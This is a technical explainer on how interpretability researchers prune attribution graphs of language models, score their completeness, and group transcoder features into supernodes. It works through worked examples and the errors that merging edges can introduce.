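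The next step keeps nodes in ranked order until they account for 80 percent of the total influence, which is 2.0 here. "Dallas" has 50 percent and "Texas" has 30 percent, so both stay and the suppressor is removed. The output also stays.

The next step prunes edges. With the suppressor gone, the inputs of "Austin" are 1 from "Dallas" and 2 from "Texas", or 1/3 and 2/3 after normalizing. An edge's score is its normalized size times the influence of its target, and the output's influence is its probability, taken here as 1. The edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", from "Texas" to "Austin" and from "Dallas" to "Texas" score 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. By default, this step keeps the edges that make up 98 percent of the total score, so all three stay. A real graph has very many tiny edges, and this step removes most of them.

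The pruned graph makes the model's preference for "Austin" look stronger than it was. The original edges into "Austin" add up to 1, but the remaining ones add up to 3 because pruning removed the feature that lowered the score. Taking absolute values means strong suppressors can stay in the graph, but the procedure can still delete a suppressor and keep what it counteracted.

Some evidence suggests that the ranking picks out nodes that matter. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured the change in the model's output. Influence over all paths predicted the size of the change better than direct edges did, and both did better than the features' activations. Less evidence supports the cutoffs. The researchers call their choice of 80 and 98 percent arbitrary and say they made it by hand to keep important paths and the graphs a manageable size. An example in the paper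 by Hanna and colleagues uses 80 and 95 percent, and users of the library can set other values.

### Completeness and replacement scores

To measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for, Ameisen and colleagues use two scores, which both compare the influence of error nodes with that of everything else. Let I(t) be the influence of node t on the output, with 1 for the output itself, and let e(t) be the share of t's normalized inputs that comes from error nodes. The completeness score is

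completeness = Σ I(t) (1 − e(t)) / Σ I(t), summed over the features and the output.

It is the average share of a node's inputs that comes from features and tokens, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is

replacement = Σ B(output, s), summed over the tokens s of the prompt.

This is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. Error nodes have no inputs, so every path followed backward from the output ends at either a token or an error node. The strengths of all these paths add up to 1, so the combined strength of the paths that end at tokens is the share.

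The four-node example has no error nodes, so the replacement and completeness scores are both 1 before pruning. Ameisen and colleagues count deleted nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph. If the suppressor is deleted, the remaining paths from "Dallas" have strengths of 0.2 and 0.4, so the replacement score falls to 0.6. "Austin" now gets 0.6 of its input from the remaining nodes, and "Texas" still gets all of its input from them. The influence of "Texas" is now only 0.4, because its path through the suppressor no longer counts. The completeness score is therefore (1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1) / 1.4, or about 0.71.

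The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because errors compound along a path. If every node gets 80 percent of its input from features and tokens, 64 percent of the influence is free of errors after two steps but only 41 percent after four. On a prompt about patent examiners that ends in "telephone", the graph with single-layer transcoders scored 0.78 on completeness and 0.37 on replacement, while the cross-layer version scored 0.80 and 0.61. Longer paths in the single-layer graph would produce this kind of gap in replacement despite similar completeness.

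Both scores depend on how many features are active, so a higher score can just reflect a larger graph. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four types of transcoder on 100 prompts. The type with the worst reconstruction had the second-highest replacement score, which the paper attributes to that transcoder's 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the competitors it describes. A high replacement score also does not mean that the features could do the model's job by themselves. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) groups the score with measures of reconstruction. It judges whether a replacement model can stand in for the original by comparing the two models' output probabilities and most likely tokens instead.

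Ameisen and colleagues show how different thresholds change the graph for one prompt, in which the model has to complete the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group".

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cuts lose less completeness per node than later ones. Going from 0.95 to 0.90 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 removes only 28 nodes and lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. A person might be able to read a graph of 27 nodes without any grouping, but by this measure more than 40 percent of the weighted input to its nodes would come from outside the diagram. The series covers a single prompt and has no obvious stopping point.

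### Choosing features by comparing two prompts

A different way to prune is to ask which features make the difference between two prompts. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, do this for cross-layer transcoders with a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. They run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted version of it. A feature's score is

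S = Σ (Δa · W_s)ᵀ g_s, summed over the places s in the model that the feature writes to.

Here Δa is the difference in the feature's activation between the two prompts, W_s is the vector it writes at s, and g_s is the gradient at s, which measures how strongly a small change there would affect the result. A feature that is equally active on both prompts has a Δa of zero, so it is left out. This lets researchers exclude background features and study what is specific to the task, but the circuit then depends on their choice of corrupted prompt.

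Scoring features one by one can miss those that matter only in combination. Chen and colleagues therefore retest features near the cutoff together with a sample of eight features that clearly passed it. If two features each restore 5 percent of the original behavior but restore 30 percent together, the extra 20 percentage points count in favor of the borderline feature.

In the main test, the model had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. According to the paper's summary of its results, 50 features chosen with this correction did as well as 75 chosen without it in both Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, leaving a third fewer features to label. The advantage was small or absent at 200 features, and on Gemma a method that actually patches features matched the corrected selection at 50.

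The circuits were far from complete. Chen and colleagues measured faithfulness with the same kind of ratio as Arora and colleagues, based on the model's preference for the right name. With 50 features, it was 0.30 for Llama and 0.34 for Gemma, with large variation between prompts. With 200 features, it rose to 0.43 and 0.55. These figures are not comparable with completeness scores, which involve no ablation. But they are a reason not to assume that the nodes in a 55-node graph with a completeness of 0.70 could produce 70 percent of the behavior. Chen and colleagues also considered budgets of 400 and 800 features but left them out of their main analysis on the assumption that people understand circuits of that size less well. They don't report testing that assumption.

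### Why the scores cannot test a grouping

Completeness and replacement scores depend only on the edges between individual nodes and on which nodes count as errors. They are therefore the same for a good grouping and a bad one, like the scores for the hand-made Dallas diagram.

In the full four-node graph, for instance, someone could group the "Texas" feature and the suppressor under the label "Texas". Both scores would still be 1. But one raises the score of "Austin" by 2 and the other lowers it by 2, so a diagram that added up their effects would show "Texas" as having no direct effect on the answer.

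Ameisen and colleagues did not score their hand-drawn diagrams because the diagrams omit features that are necessary but uninteresting. They suggest that future work could compare similar prompts and set aside the features that all of them share, which would at least separate the uninteresting omissions from the important ones. They also did not measure whether their groups of features are coherent, and left readers to check that the groupings make sense.

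## How do researchers group components by hand?

To check whether a group of features makes sense, a reader needs to know how the researchers formed it. For many published diagrams, someone went through the nodes one at a time and decided which belonged together. Researchers sorted the parts of neural networks this way several years before the first attribution graphs of language models.

### Neuron families and head classes

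In 2020, researchers studying InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, sorted the 1,056 neurons in its first five layers into families after noticing that a dozen neurons would often detect the same thing in different orientations or colors. Curve detectors are one such family, and *Curve Circuits*, an article from the same project, includes a diagram of how the earlier families lead up to it. Grouping neurons into a family meant only that they detect similar things. The researchers called the families ad hoc. They suspected that some were real but regarded many others as categories of convenience, and they had spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons. Similar families appeared in other vision networks, which is some evidence that the sorting is not entirely arbitrary.

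In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they grouped into seven classes. They assigned each class a role in an algorithm that finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other.

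| Class | Claimed role |
|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | Copy information about a word to the position after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction Heads | Detect the same repetition with the help of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition Heads | Turn the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name Mover Heads | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
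| Negative Name Mover Heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | Copy the name if the Name Mover Heads are disabled |

The evidence is better for some classes of heads than for others. If the Name Mover Heads copy names, passing a name through one should give that name a high score. For all three heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. For the Duplicate Token Heads, Wang and colleagues checked the attention patterns on random text but skipped further tests for lack of time. Induction heads usually continue repeated patterns, but in this circuit their output serves as a pointer to the first "John". The researchers did not work out how it does this.

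The Backup Name Mover Heads share a role only when other heads are missing. When the researchers disabled all the Name Mover Heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over. The researchers classed the eight heads with the largest direct effect after this change as backups. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like Name Mover Heads, two copied both names equally, one favored the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. There would be little reason to put all eight in one box in a diagram of the intact model.

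The researchers also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The results were similar when they removed one whole class at a time. They then searched for the sets of heads whose removal made the results differ most. For the worst set, the circuit's preference for the right name differed from the model's by 3.09 logits, compared with a preference of 3.56 in the intact model. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes. A test that always treats a group as a unit can therefore miss errors that appear only when groups are split.

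The class names are still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the Name Mover and S-Inhibition classes as background for a new study of the same task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer from GPT-5 that lists the classes with their "canonical" heads. The answer attributes the circuit to Anthropic, although most of the people who discovered it worked at Redwood Research. It also describes the S-Inhibition Heads as suppressing the subject's logit, but Wang and colleagues found that these heads change where the Name Mover Heads attend.

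### Anthropic's criteria for a supernode

An attribution graph has far more nodes than GPT-2 small has heads, and each prompt activates different features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore form new groups for every graph, using an interface where a researcher selects nodes and merges them into supernodes. They may group nodes that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output tokens, or have similar incoming and outgoing edges. Their choice of criterion depends on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They also generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes with the same sign. The sign preference would rule out a supernode that combines "Texas" with a feature that lowers the score of "Austin".

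These preferences don't determine the groups. In the Dallas graph, the "Dallas" features promote the "Texas" features, and both sets have positive effects on "Austin". The two sets meet both preferences, but they need separate boxes because the diagram is meant to show that the model reasons in two steps, and a single box would hide the intermediate step. A single box might be enough for a different claim, such as that the answer depends on the place name and the word "capital".

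The three kinds of similarity can also point to different groups. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Some features are active on "4 + 5" and, by default, push the model to say "9". On this prompt, they also activate later features that use the 9 as an intermediate result. A researcher grouping features by their direct effect on the output would put the "4 + 5" features with others that promote the wrong answer, while one grouping by connections would put them on the path that leads to 27.

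Researchers can also choose which features to include in a group by how much each one influences the model's output. Haiku has many features that seem to be active only on the word "small". To study how the model finds the opposite of "small", Lindsey and colleagues picked the ones with the most influence on the answer. A box labeled "small" can therefore stand for only some of the features that fit the label. The researchers settle on labels and groups before they run steering experiments, so they can't adjust a group to make an experiment succeed.

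### Three features for "Digital"

A group can suit one question and not another, as in the diagram Ameisen and colleagues draw for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". Three main paths run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the completion "DAG". Each word leads to a box for saying its first letter in the right place, and further boxes combine the letters.

The "Digital" box contains three features, which respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Those differences don't matter here because the model needs only the word's first letter, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. On a prompt where the output depends on whether "digital" should be capitalized, the differences in case could matter a lot, and the same box would hide them.

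The edges behind the drawing show that the boundaries took some judgment. One feature in the "say DA_" box receives 0.098, 0.045 and 0.017 from the three "Digital" features. It receives 0.016 from a fourth, for "digital" in compound nouns, which Ameisen and colleagues left out of the "Digital" box. These edges give little reason to include the weakest of the three and exclude the fourth. The excluded feature is in layer 9 and the others are in layer 1, which may explain the choice. Leaving it out loses little, since the other three supply about 91 percent of the four features' combined input to the "say DA_" feature.

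The same list of edges contains an exception to the sign preference. The edges from three members of the "Group" box to that "say DA_" feature have values of 0.007, −0.005 and −0.011. These values are too small to change the interpretation of the circuit, but they show that the researchers treat the preference as a guideline.

The drawing also doesn't show how many features each box contains. The "say D_" box has six and the "say _A" box has one. Boxes can stand for quite different amounts of the model's activity, which affects how strongly the model reacts when researchers steer a box.

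### A box labeled "Michael Jordan"

The members of the "Digital" group have a word in common. Ameisen and colleagues formed a much more mixed group for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball". Their diagram has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other runs from the mixed group, which covers Michael Jordan and other celebrities, to features about basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

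The Jordan box contains features sensitive to "Michael", a layer 1 feature that recognizes the two names together, and features for other celebrities. It also contains polysemantic features that are active on both "Michael Jordan" and unrelated things. One of these is more active on the word "synergy" than on the basketball player. The researchers include such features if they share a facet relevant to the prompt.

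Using a single box is defensible because the diagram's claim is that the person and the word "sport" contribute along separate paths, and showing this doesn't require knowing how the model recognized the person. But Ameisen and colleagues write that a complex set of mechanisms seems to supply the information about Jordan at his last name, and the box covers all of them. A reader can't tell from the box whether the model first recognizes the name and then retrieves facts about the man, or whether many partly relevant features add up to something that works like "Michael Jordan".

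The label is also a poor guide to the group's activity on other prompts. Someone who took it literally would expect every feature in the group to be inactive on an article about corporate mergers, but the "synergy" feature might well be active there. This grouping would also be unsuitable for studying how the model distinguishes Jordan from other celebrities, because it would merge the features that need to stay separate.

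### 36 + 59

Addition prompts allow a much better check of what a feature does than a sample of text. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and plotted each feature's activity on a grid with one cell per pair of numbers. The plot fully describes the feature's activity on these prompts. A feature for sums that end in 5 fills 1,000 cells, which form diagonal lines. A feature for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 would fill 100 cells, spaced ten apart in both directions.

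The grouped diagram for 36 + 59 has parallel paths. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to "the sum is near 92". In another, features for a last digit of 6 and a last digit of 9 lead to "the sum ends in 5". The paths meet near the end of the model, where the two results together give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

This would be hard to see from the individual features, since even in the smaller 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent on two-digit addition. The grouped view is also enough to cast doubt on the model's own account. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school (add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens), but the diagram shows no such sequence.

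The diagram has lookup-table features between the features for the two numbers and those for their sum. To simplify the diagram, someone could merge the lookup-table feature for last digits 6 and 9 with the feature for "the sum ends in 5". The merged group would fit the criteria quite well, because the first feature promotes the second and both raise the scores of numbers that end in 5, but it would hide a step that the model needs.

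The reason lies in how a feature's inputs combine. With attention patterns frozen, the contributions of the two numbers to a feature's pre-activation simply add up:

h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c.

Here u(a) comes from the first number, v(b) from the second, and c is a constant. It follows that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4),

because both sides contain the same terms. If a feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both values on the left are above its threshold. At least one value on the right must then be above it too, so the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, although these add up to 4 and 6. A feature that takes its input directly from the two numbers therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" in general. Something has to come in between, and the lookup-table features fill that place. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It applies to the model's own neurons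 as well as to transcoder features.

The boxes also hide differences in precision. Some features respond to a narrow range of numbers and others to a wide one, and a label such as "near 92" doesn't give the width. Ameisen and colleagues let readers of the interactive version see how much the features in a box vary. Their drawing has three paths because it separates a path of moderate precision from one of low precision. Lindsey and colleagues describe the same calculation as two paths, one for the rough size and one for the last digit. Both descriptions are reasonable, but a reader who counted paths to learn how many methods the model uses would get a different number from each.

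The plots also exposed labeling mistakes. When Ameisen and colleagues had only text examples, they took a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to be a feature for "the sum ends in 5", because of the numbers that came next in the text. They also had trouble distinguishing rough features of different widths, and couldn't always tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or those numbers were just common in the sample. With labels like these, a researcher could easily have put the lookup-table feature and the sum feature in the same box. The researchers expect worse mistakes in areas that have no such plots, such as the many kinds of refusal features. They suspect that labels like "harmful request" and "unknown entity" cover features with specialized roles at different depths of the model.

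The plots describe a feature completely only on those 10,000 prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found the same lookup-table feature active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the founding, gives the volume's publication year, 1995, so the model is again adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Because a citation looks little like a sum, someone who grouped features by context could easily have put this one with features for bibliographies.

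### The cost of grouping by hand

Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand because a single feature often accounts for only part of a mechanism. They describe the process as labor-intensive, somewhat subjective and likely to lose information. They also tried to cluster features automatically, by decoder vectors or by connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications" and link to interactive graphs so that readers can see the underlying detail.

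Readers can only partly judge whether a group is coherent. They can open a box and object to a member, but they would have to search the rest of the graph to find a feature that was wrongly left out. They also start from the researchers' labels, which may be wrong. A fairer check would be to have two people group the same graph separately and compare the results. This would show how much the groups depend on who draws the diagram, though even high agreement wouldn't prove that they match the model's mechanisms.

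Manual groups also make it hard to compare prompts, because different members of a group may be active on each one. Lindsey and colleagues drew similar diagrams for prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The boxes they labeled as multilingual contain 27 features, 20 of which are active on all three prompts. This supports the claim that the languages share much of the mechanism. But only 10 of those 20 appear in all three pruned graphs, because the others fall below the pruning threshold in at least one language. Boxes with the same name in two diagrams can therefore contain different features, and part of that difference may come from the pruning threshold.

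## What does an arrow between two groups mean?

When researchers group features into boxes, they also have to merge the edges between them. Up to 30 edges can run from a box of six features to a box of five, and a single arrow in the diagram stands for all of them. Ameisen and colleagues describe the arrows in their diagrams as the direct effect of a token or a group of features on other features and the output. A direct effect excludes anything that passes through a third feature. If the "Dallas" features affected "Austin" only through a feature that the researcher had left out, the diagram would have no arrow between the two boxes.

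### The rule in Anthropic's interface

Ameisen and colleagues give a formula for the arrows in an appendix. For a source group S and a target group T, it amounts to

arrow(S→T) = Σ e(t) p(t) / Σ e(t), summed over the members t of T.

Judging by the paper's notation, p(t) is the share of t's input that comes from the members of S, and e(t) is the share that comes from outside T. The arrow from S to T is then the average of p(t) over the features in T, weighted by e(t). A feature counts for less if it gets much of its input from other features in T, presumably because it is less informative about what drives T from outside.

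In an invented example, the "Texas" box has two features, t1 and t2. Feature t1 gets 3 units of input from "Dallas" and 1 from elsewhere outside the box, so the share of its input from outside (e) is 1 and the share from "Dallas" (p) is 0.75. Feature t2 gets 1 unit from "Dallas", 1 from elsewhere and 2 from t1, so e is 0.5 and p is 0.25. The arrow from "Dallas" is (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) / 1.5, or about 0.58. The same calculation gives 0.25 for all other outside sources. The two values add up to 0.83 rather than 1 because part of t2's input comes from inside the box. A reader therefore can't take 0.58 to mean that "Dallas" supplies 58 percent of the outside input to "Texas".

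The *circuit-tracer* library of Hanna and colleagues uses the same interface to draw grouped graphs with weighted edges. Neuronpedia hosts graphs from the library in a format based on Anthropic's (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). Diagrams from both tools should therefore follow Anthropic's rule, unless someone has changed the code. In *circuit-tracer*, users prune the graph before opening it in the interface, so pruned edges can't contribute to an arrow.

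### Other ways to combine edges

The choice of rule can determine whether an arrow appears. In another invented example, a feature gets input from three groups. Group P has one edge of +4 and one of −4, group Q has one edge of +3, and group R has thirty edges of +0.1.

| Rule | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the edges with their signs | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Add their absolute values | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Divide the absolute values by their total | 57% | 21% | 21% |
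| Drop edges smaller than 0.5, then add with signs | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Signed sums have the clearest meaning. Since each feature's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation h(t), adding them up for all members of T gives

Σ h(t) = Σ W(S→T), summed over all source groups S,

where W(S→T) is the signed sum of the edges from S to T, and T itself counts as one of the sources. A signed sum therefore preserves the total input from one group to another on this prompt. That total is useful for experiments, because a feature's activation equals its pre-activation when it is above the threshold. When Ameisen and colleagues steer one supernode, they plot the total activation of the others, which is the quantity that signed sums break down by source.

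However, these totals depend on the units of each feature. Doubling a feature's encoder vector and threshold while halving its decoder vectors leaves its effect on the model unchanged, but it doubles the feature's activation and all its incoming edges, so the feature counts for more in its group's total. Training doesn't determine the units, because the sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends only on activation multiplied by decoder length, which stays the same. Shares avoid this problem because the units cancel out. But they hide how active a group is, so a barely active group can have arrows as thick as those of a very active one.

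Summing absolute values avoids cancellation but doesn't distinguish promotion from suppression. In the "DAG" diagram, for example, the edges from three "Group" features to a "say DA_" feature have mixed signs. Their signed sum is −0.009 and their absolute sum is 0.023. Drawing one arrow for the positive total of 0.007 and another for the negative total of −0.016 would show both promotion and suppression. Some of Anthropic's diagrams, such as the one for Michael Jordan, do distinguish signs.

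Showing only the strongest connections makes a diagram easier to read, but the result depends on when the weak ones are dropped. Group R has the same total effect as group Q, but it vanishes if small edges are removed before merging. Anthropic also prunes before grouping, although it ranks edges by their influence on the output instead of using a fixed cutoff. A missing arrow can therefore mean the influence was spread over many features. This is more likely with a large transcoder, whose features tend to be narrower.

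### Edges that cancel

With signed sums, group P gets no arrow, like the earlier box that combined "Texas" with the suppressor. On this prompt, omitting the arrow is correct in one sense, since removing the whole group would have no direct effect on the target. But removing only the member with the positive edge would lower the target's input by 4, which a reader of the diagram would have no reason to expect.

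The missing arrow is more misleading when the two edges go to different features in the target box. Suppose that P raises t1 by 4 and lowers t2 by 4, and that each unit of t1 raises the score of "Austin" by 1 while each unit of t2 lowers it by 1. Both changes favor "Austin", so P raises the score by 8 through a box to which it has no arrow. Ameisen and colleagues prefer group members whose effects have the same sign, which helps to prevent this. Automatic grouping doesn't always have that safeguard. In tests of clustering methods for *ADAG*, the share of within-group pairs that had entirely opposite effects on the output ranged from zero to more than 22 percent.

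Opposing effects can also cancel within a single edge of the original graph, because each edge sums the source's influence across all attention heads and, with cross-layer transcoders, across every layer the source writes to. Looking at individual features therefore doesn't reveal every opposing effect.

### Paths that don't exist

Two correct arrows can suggest a path that the model doesn't use. Suppose that the "Texas" box contains a feature t1 for the state's geography and a feature t2 for its government. The "Dallas" features activate only t1, and only t2 promotes "Austin", while something else in the prompt keeps t2 active. The grouped diagram would show

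Dallas → Texas → Austin,

although no influence runs from "Dallas" through either feature to "Austin". This is an invented case. In the real experiments on Haiku, suppressing "Dallas" did change the answer.

The size of the error has an exact formula if the effects are linear. Let x_i be the amount that "Dallas" adds to member i of the box, and let y_i be the effect of one unit of that member's activation on "Austin". The true effect through a box of n members is Σ x_i y_i. A reader who knows only the group totals has to assume that the input spreads evenly, which gives an estimate of (Σ x_i)(Σ y_i)/n. The two are related by

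Σ x_i y_i = (Σ x_i)(Σ y_i)/n + n · Cov(x, y),

where the covariance Cov(x, y) is the average of (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ), and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of x and y. It is positive if members with large inputs from "Dallas" also tend to have large effects on "Austin", and negative if they tend to have small ones.

In the example, let x = (4, 0) and y = (0, 5). The estimate is 4 × 5 / 2 = 10. The covariance is −5, so the correction is −10 and the true effect is 0. The estimate can also be too low. With y = (5, 0), it is still 10, but the true effect is 20.

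The error vanishes when the covariance is zero. This happens if "Dallas" adds the same amount to every member, or if every member has the same effect on "Austin" per unit of activation. It can also happen when both vary, if members that receive larger inputs don't tend to have larger or smaller effects. So the features in a box don't have to be identical, as long as they match in either their input from "Dallas" or their effect on "Austin".

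The arbitrary units of the features affect this estimate too. With x = (2, 2) and y = (3, 3), the estimate and the true effect are both 12. Doubling the activation unit of t1 as described above changes x to (4, 2) and y to (1.5, 3). The model and the true effect stay the same, but the estimate rises to 13.5.

Anthropic's rule uses shares, but it can suggest the same false path. Suppose t1 gets all its input from "Dallas", t2 gets none, and "Austin" gets all its input from t2. The arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" is then 0.5 and the arrow from "Texas" to "Austin" is 1. Multiplying the two suggests that half of the input to "Austin" traces back to "Dallas", when none of it does. A researcher can avoid this by calculating the influence along all paths between individual nodes and then adding up the results by group. The tools already have the necessary influence matrix because they use it for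 pruning.

*ADAG* loses the same information when it describes a group. It averages the members' input and output profiles separately, so the description doesn't show whether the members that respond to "Dallas" are the ones that promote "Austin". Its clustering method makes a large error less likely, because it gives two features a high similarity score only if both their inputs and their outputs are alike. Patel and colleagues' pipeline groups features by their descriptions and, as they acknowledge, ignores the features' influence on one another. Two "Texas" features with similar descriptions can have quite different edges, and the pipeline could still group them together.

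### Larger changes and activation thresholds

The covariance formula assumes that a change in a feature's input produces an equal change in its activation. This holds for small changes, but every feature has a threshold below which it is inactive. Suppose that t1 has a threshold of 2 and a pre-activation of 5, of which 4 comes from "Dallas". Reducing the contribution of "Dallas" by 1 lowers the activation from 5 to 4, as the linear calculation predicts. For removing "Dallas" altogether, the same calculation predicts an activation of 1. But 1 is below the threshold, so the activation falls to 0, and the effect on anything that depends on t1 is larger than the arrows indicate.

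A change can also activate features that were inactive and therefore missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues note that these features could partly correct for a perturbation and reduce its effect. Their steering experiments often use large changes, such as reversing the sign of every activation in a box, so even a group with a covariance of zero may not respond as its arrows predict.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) accounts for such nonlinear effects when it builds an attribution graph for the effect of steering. It adds up the effects as steering increases from zero to full strength, instead of relying on the slope at one point. Edges take more computation than nodes, because each source or target needs an additional pass through the model, so the researchers calculate edges only among the most important features. The method makes individual edges better suited to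 large changes, but merging them afterwards can still create false paths.

### Loops that the original graph didn't have

An attribution graph has no loops, because influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones. Merging features from different layers can create loops. Suppose an early "Texas" feature activates a "US state" feature, which activates a late "Texas" feature, which promotes "Austin". If a researcher puts both "Texas" features in one box, the diagram has an arrow from "Texas" to "US state" and another back. The chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features in the single-layer graph would become a loop in the same way.

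The model does each step once, at a fixed depth, though a reader might take the loop to mean that the model goes back and forth between the two concepts until it settles on an answer. The arrows can also mislead readers about which steps are necessary. Suppose that the early "Texas" feature gets all its input from "Dallas" and the late one gets all its input from "US state". Under Anthropic's rule, both arrows into the "Texas" box have a value of 0.5. Half of the influence on "Austin" then seems to come from "Dallas" through "Texas" without involving "US state", but in the original graph all of it passes through "US state".

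A diagram can show a loop between boxes even when no influence returns to the box it came from. If one "Texas" feature activates one "US state" feature, and a different "US state" feature activates a different "Texas" feature, the two boxes will have arrows in both directions between them, even if the two pairs aren't connected.

One remedy is to split a box by depth, for example into "Texas (early)" and "Texas (late)", but this makes the diagram larger. Another is to merge only within a layer. *DifFRACT* merges nodes for the same feature at different positions, and merges error nodes only within the same layer and stream (image or text). This can't create loops when edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, and it reduced the number of edges by factors of 5 and 3. But the diagram no longer shows where in the image or text the feature was active, and still has separate nodes for similar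 features in different layers. Patel and colleagues write that their method ignores layers and positions. It does require a group of output features, such as "say Austin", to contain only output features, which is a partial safeguard.

### Measuring what a summary loses

Computer scientists developed measures of this kind of loss for other large networks, such as social networks and the web. *Graph Summarization with Bounded Error* (Navlakha, Rastogi and Shrivastava, 2008) stores a summary together with a list of corrections. An arrow between two groups means that every member of one is connected to every member of the other, and the corrections list the exceptions. The best grouping minimizes the combined length of the summary and the corrections. *GraSS* (LeFevre and Terzi, 2010) instead records how many edges connect each pair of groups. It assumes that these edges are spread evenly over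 all possible pairs of members, and measures the reconstruction error as the average difference between this guess and the actual graph over all pairs of nodes.

The second measure is easy to adapt to circuit edges, which have sizes and signs. In the false-path example, spreading x = (4, 0) evenly gives (2, 2), a total error of 4. Spreading y = (0, 5) evenly gives (2.5, 2.5), a total error of 5, so the two errors sum to 9. The sum is also 9 for y = (5, 0), although the diagram overstates the path by 10 in the first case and understates it by 10 in the second. For y = (2.5, 2.5), the sum is 4 and the diagram's estimate for the path is exactly right. Reconstruction error can therefore show that members differ, but not whether the differences matter for a particular path.

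The average error can also be low simply because most pairs have no edge. If a graph has a million possible pairs and 1,000 edges of size 1, a summary with no edges has an average error of 0.001. A circuit tool would have to compare its summary's average error with that of an empty summary, or give more weight to edges that influence the output more.

Readers of circuit diagrams may find the list of corrections more useful than a single score. A note that "Dallas" activates only t1 and that only t2 promotes "Austin" would rule out the false path. If a box needs many such notes, the researcher should probably split it.

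### When merging is exact

A Markov chain is a random process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The theory of Markov chains has a condition for merging states without error, which applies here because the normalized edges into a node add up to 1, as probabilities do. A walker could start at the output and move backward, choosing each input with a probability equal to its normalized edge. A node's influence on the output is then the average number of times the walker visits it.

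A grouping is lumpable if the walker's probability of moving to any given box is the same from every member of its current box. The grouped diagram then gives exactly the right strength for every path between boxes. An equitable partition is the corresponding idea for graphs whose edges have no sizes. In an equitable partition, all nodes in a group have the same number of connections to any given group. The false-path example isn't lumpable, because t1 gets all its input from "Dallas" and t2 gets none.

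Real boxes are unlikely to meet the condition exactly, but some will come closer than others. The three "Digital" features presumably get most of their input from the same word, while the inputs of the mixed features in the Michael Jordan box probably differ much more, so a path through the "Digital" box is safer to follow than one through the Jordan box.

Exact lumpability also conflicts with Anthropic's preference for supernodes whose members promote one another. The earliest member of a box can't get input from the others, so all members can have the same probabilities only if no member gets input from another. A weaker condition avoids this conflict by requiring only that the input each member gets from outside the box comes from the other boxes in the same proportions. Under Anthropic's rule, the arrows into a box then have the right sizes relative to one another, and dividing them by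 their sum gives the exact shares. This condition also rules out loops. If two boxes pointed at each other, every member would need input from the other box, but the earliest feature in the two boxes can't get any because the other box has no earlier feature.

These conditions concern how strong an influence is, not whether it is positive or negative, because the walker's probabilities come from absolute values. Researchers also have to check the conditions for each prompt, because a grouping that meets them on the Dallas prompt may fail them on one about Oakland, even if the same features are active. The conditions apply only to the graph, whereas causal abstraction requires interventions on the model itself to have the effects that the coarser description predicts.

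## Can software do the grouping?

The conditions for exact merging describe an ideal grouping but not how to find one. In most published diagrams a person did the grouping, and several teams have tried to automate it. Ameisen and colleagues first tried clustering features by decoder vectors or by the graph's adjacency matrix (the table of all its edges), but the results fell short of what they needed. They give no scores, so it is hard to know by how much.

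Clustering features by their decoder vectors can't take the prompt into account, because a feature's decoder vector is the same on every prompt. The three "Digital" features, for example, belong together only where capitalization doesn't matter. The adjacency matrix does change with the prompt, but two features with the same role can look different in it if they are in different layers. A feature in layer 1 can have edges to features in layer 5, for instance, while a feature in layer 9 can't.

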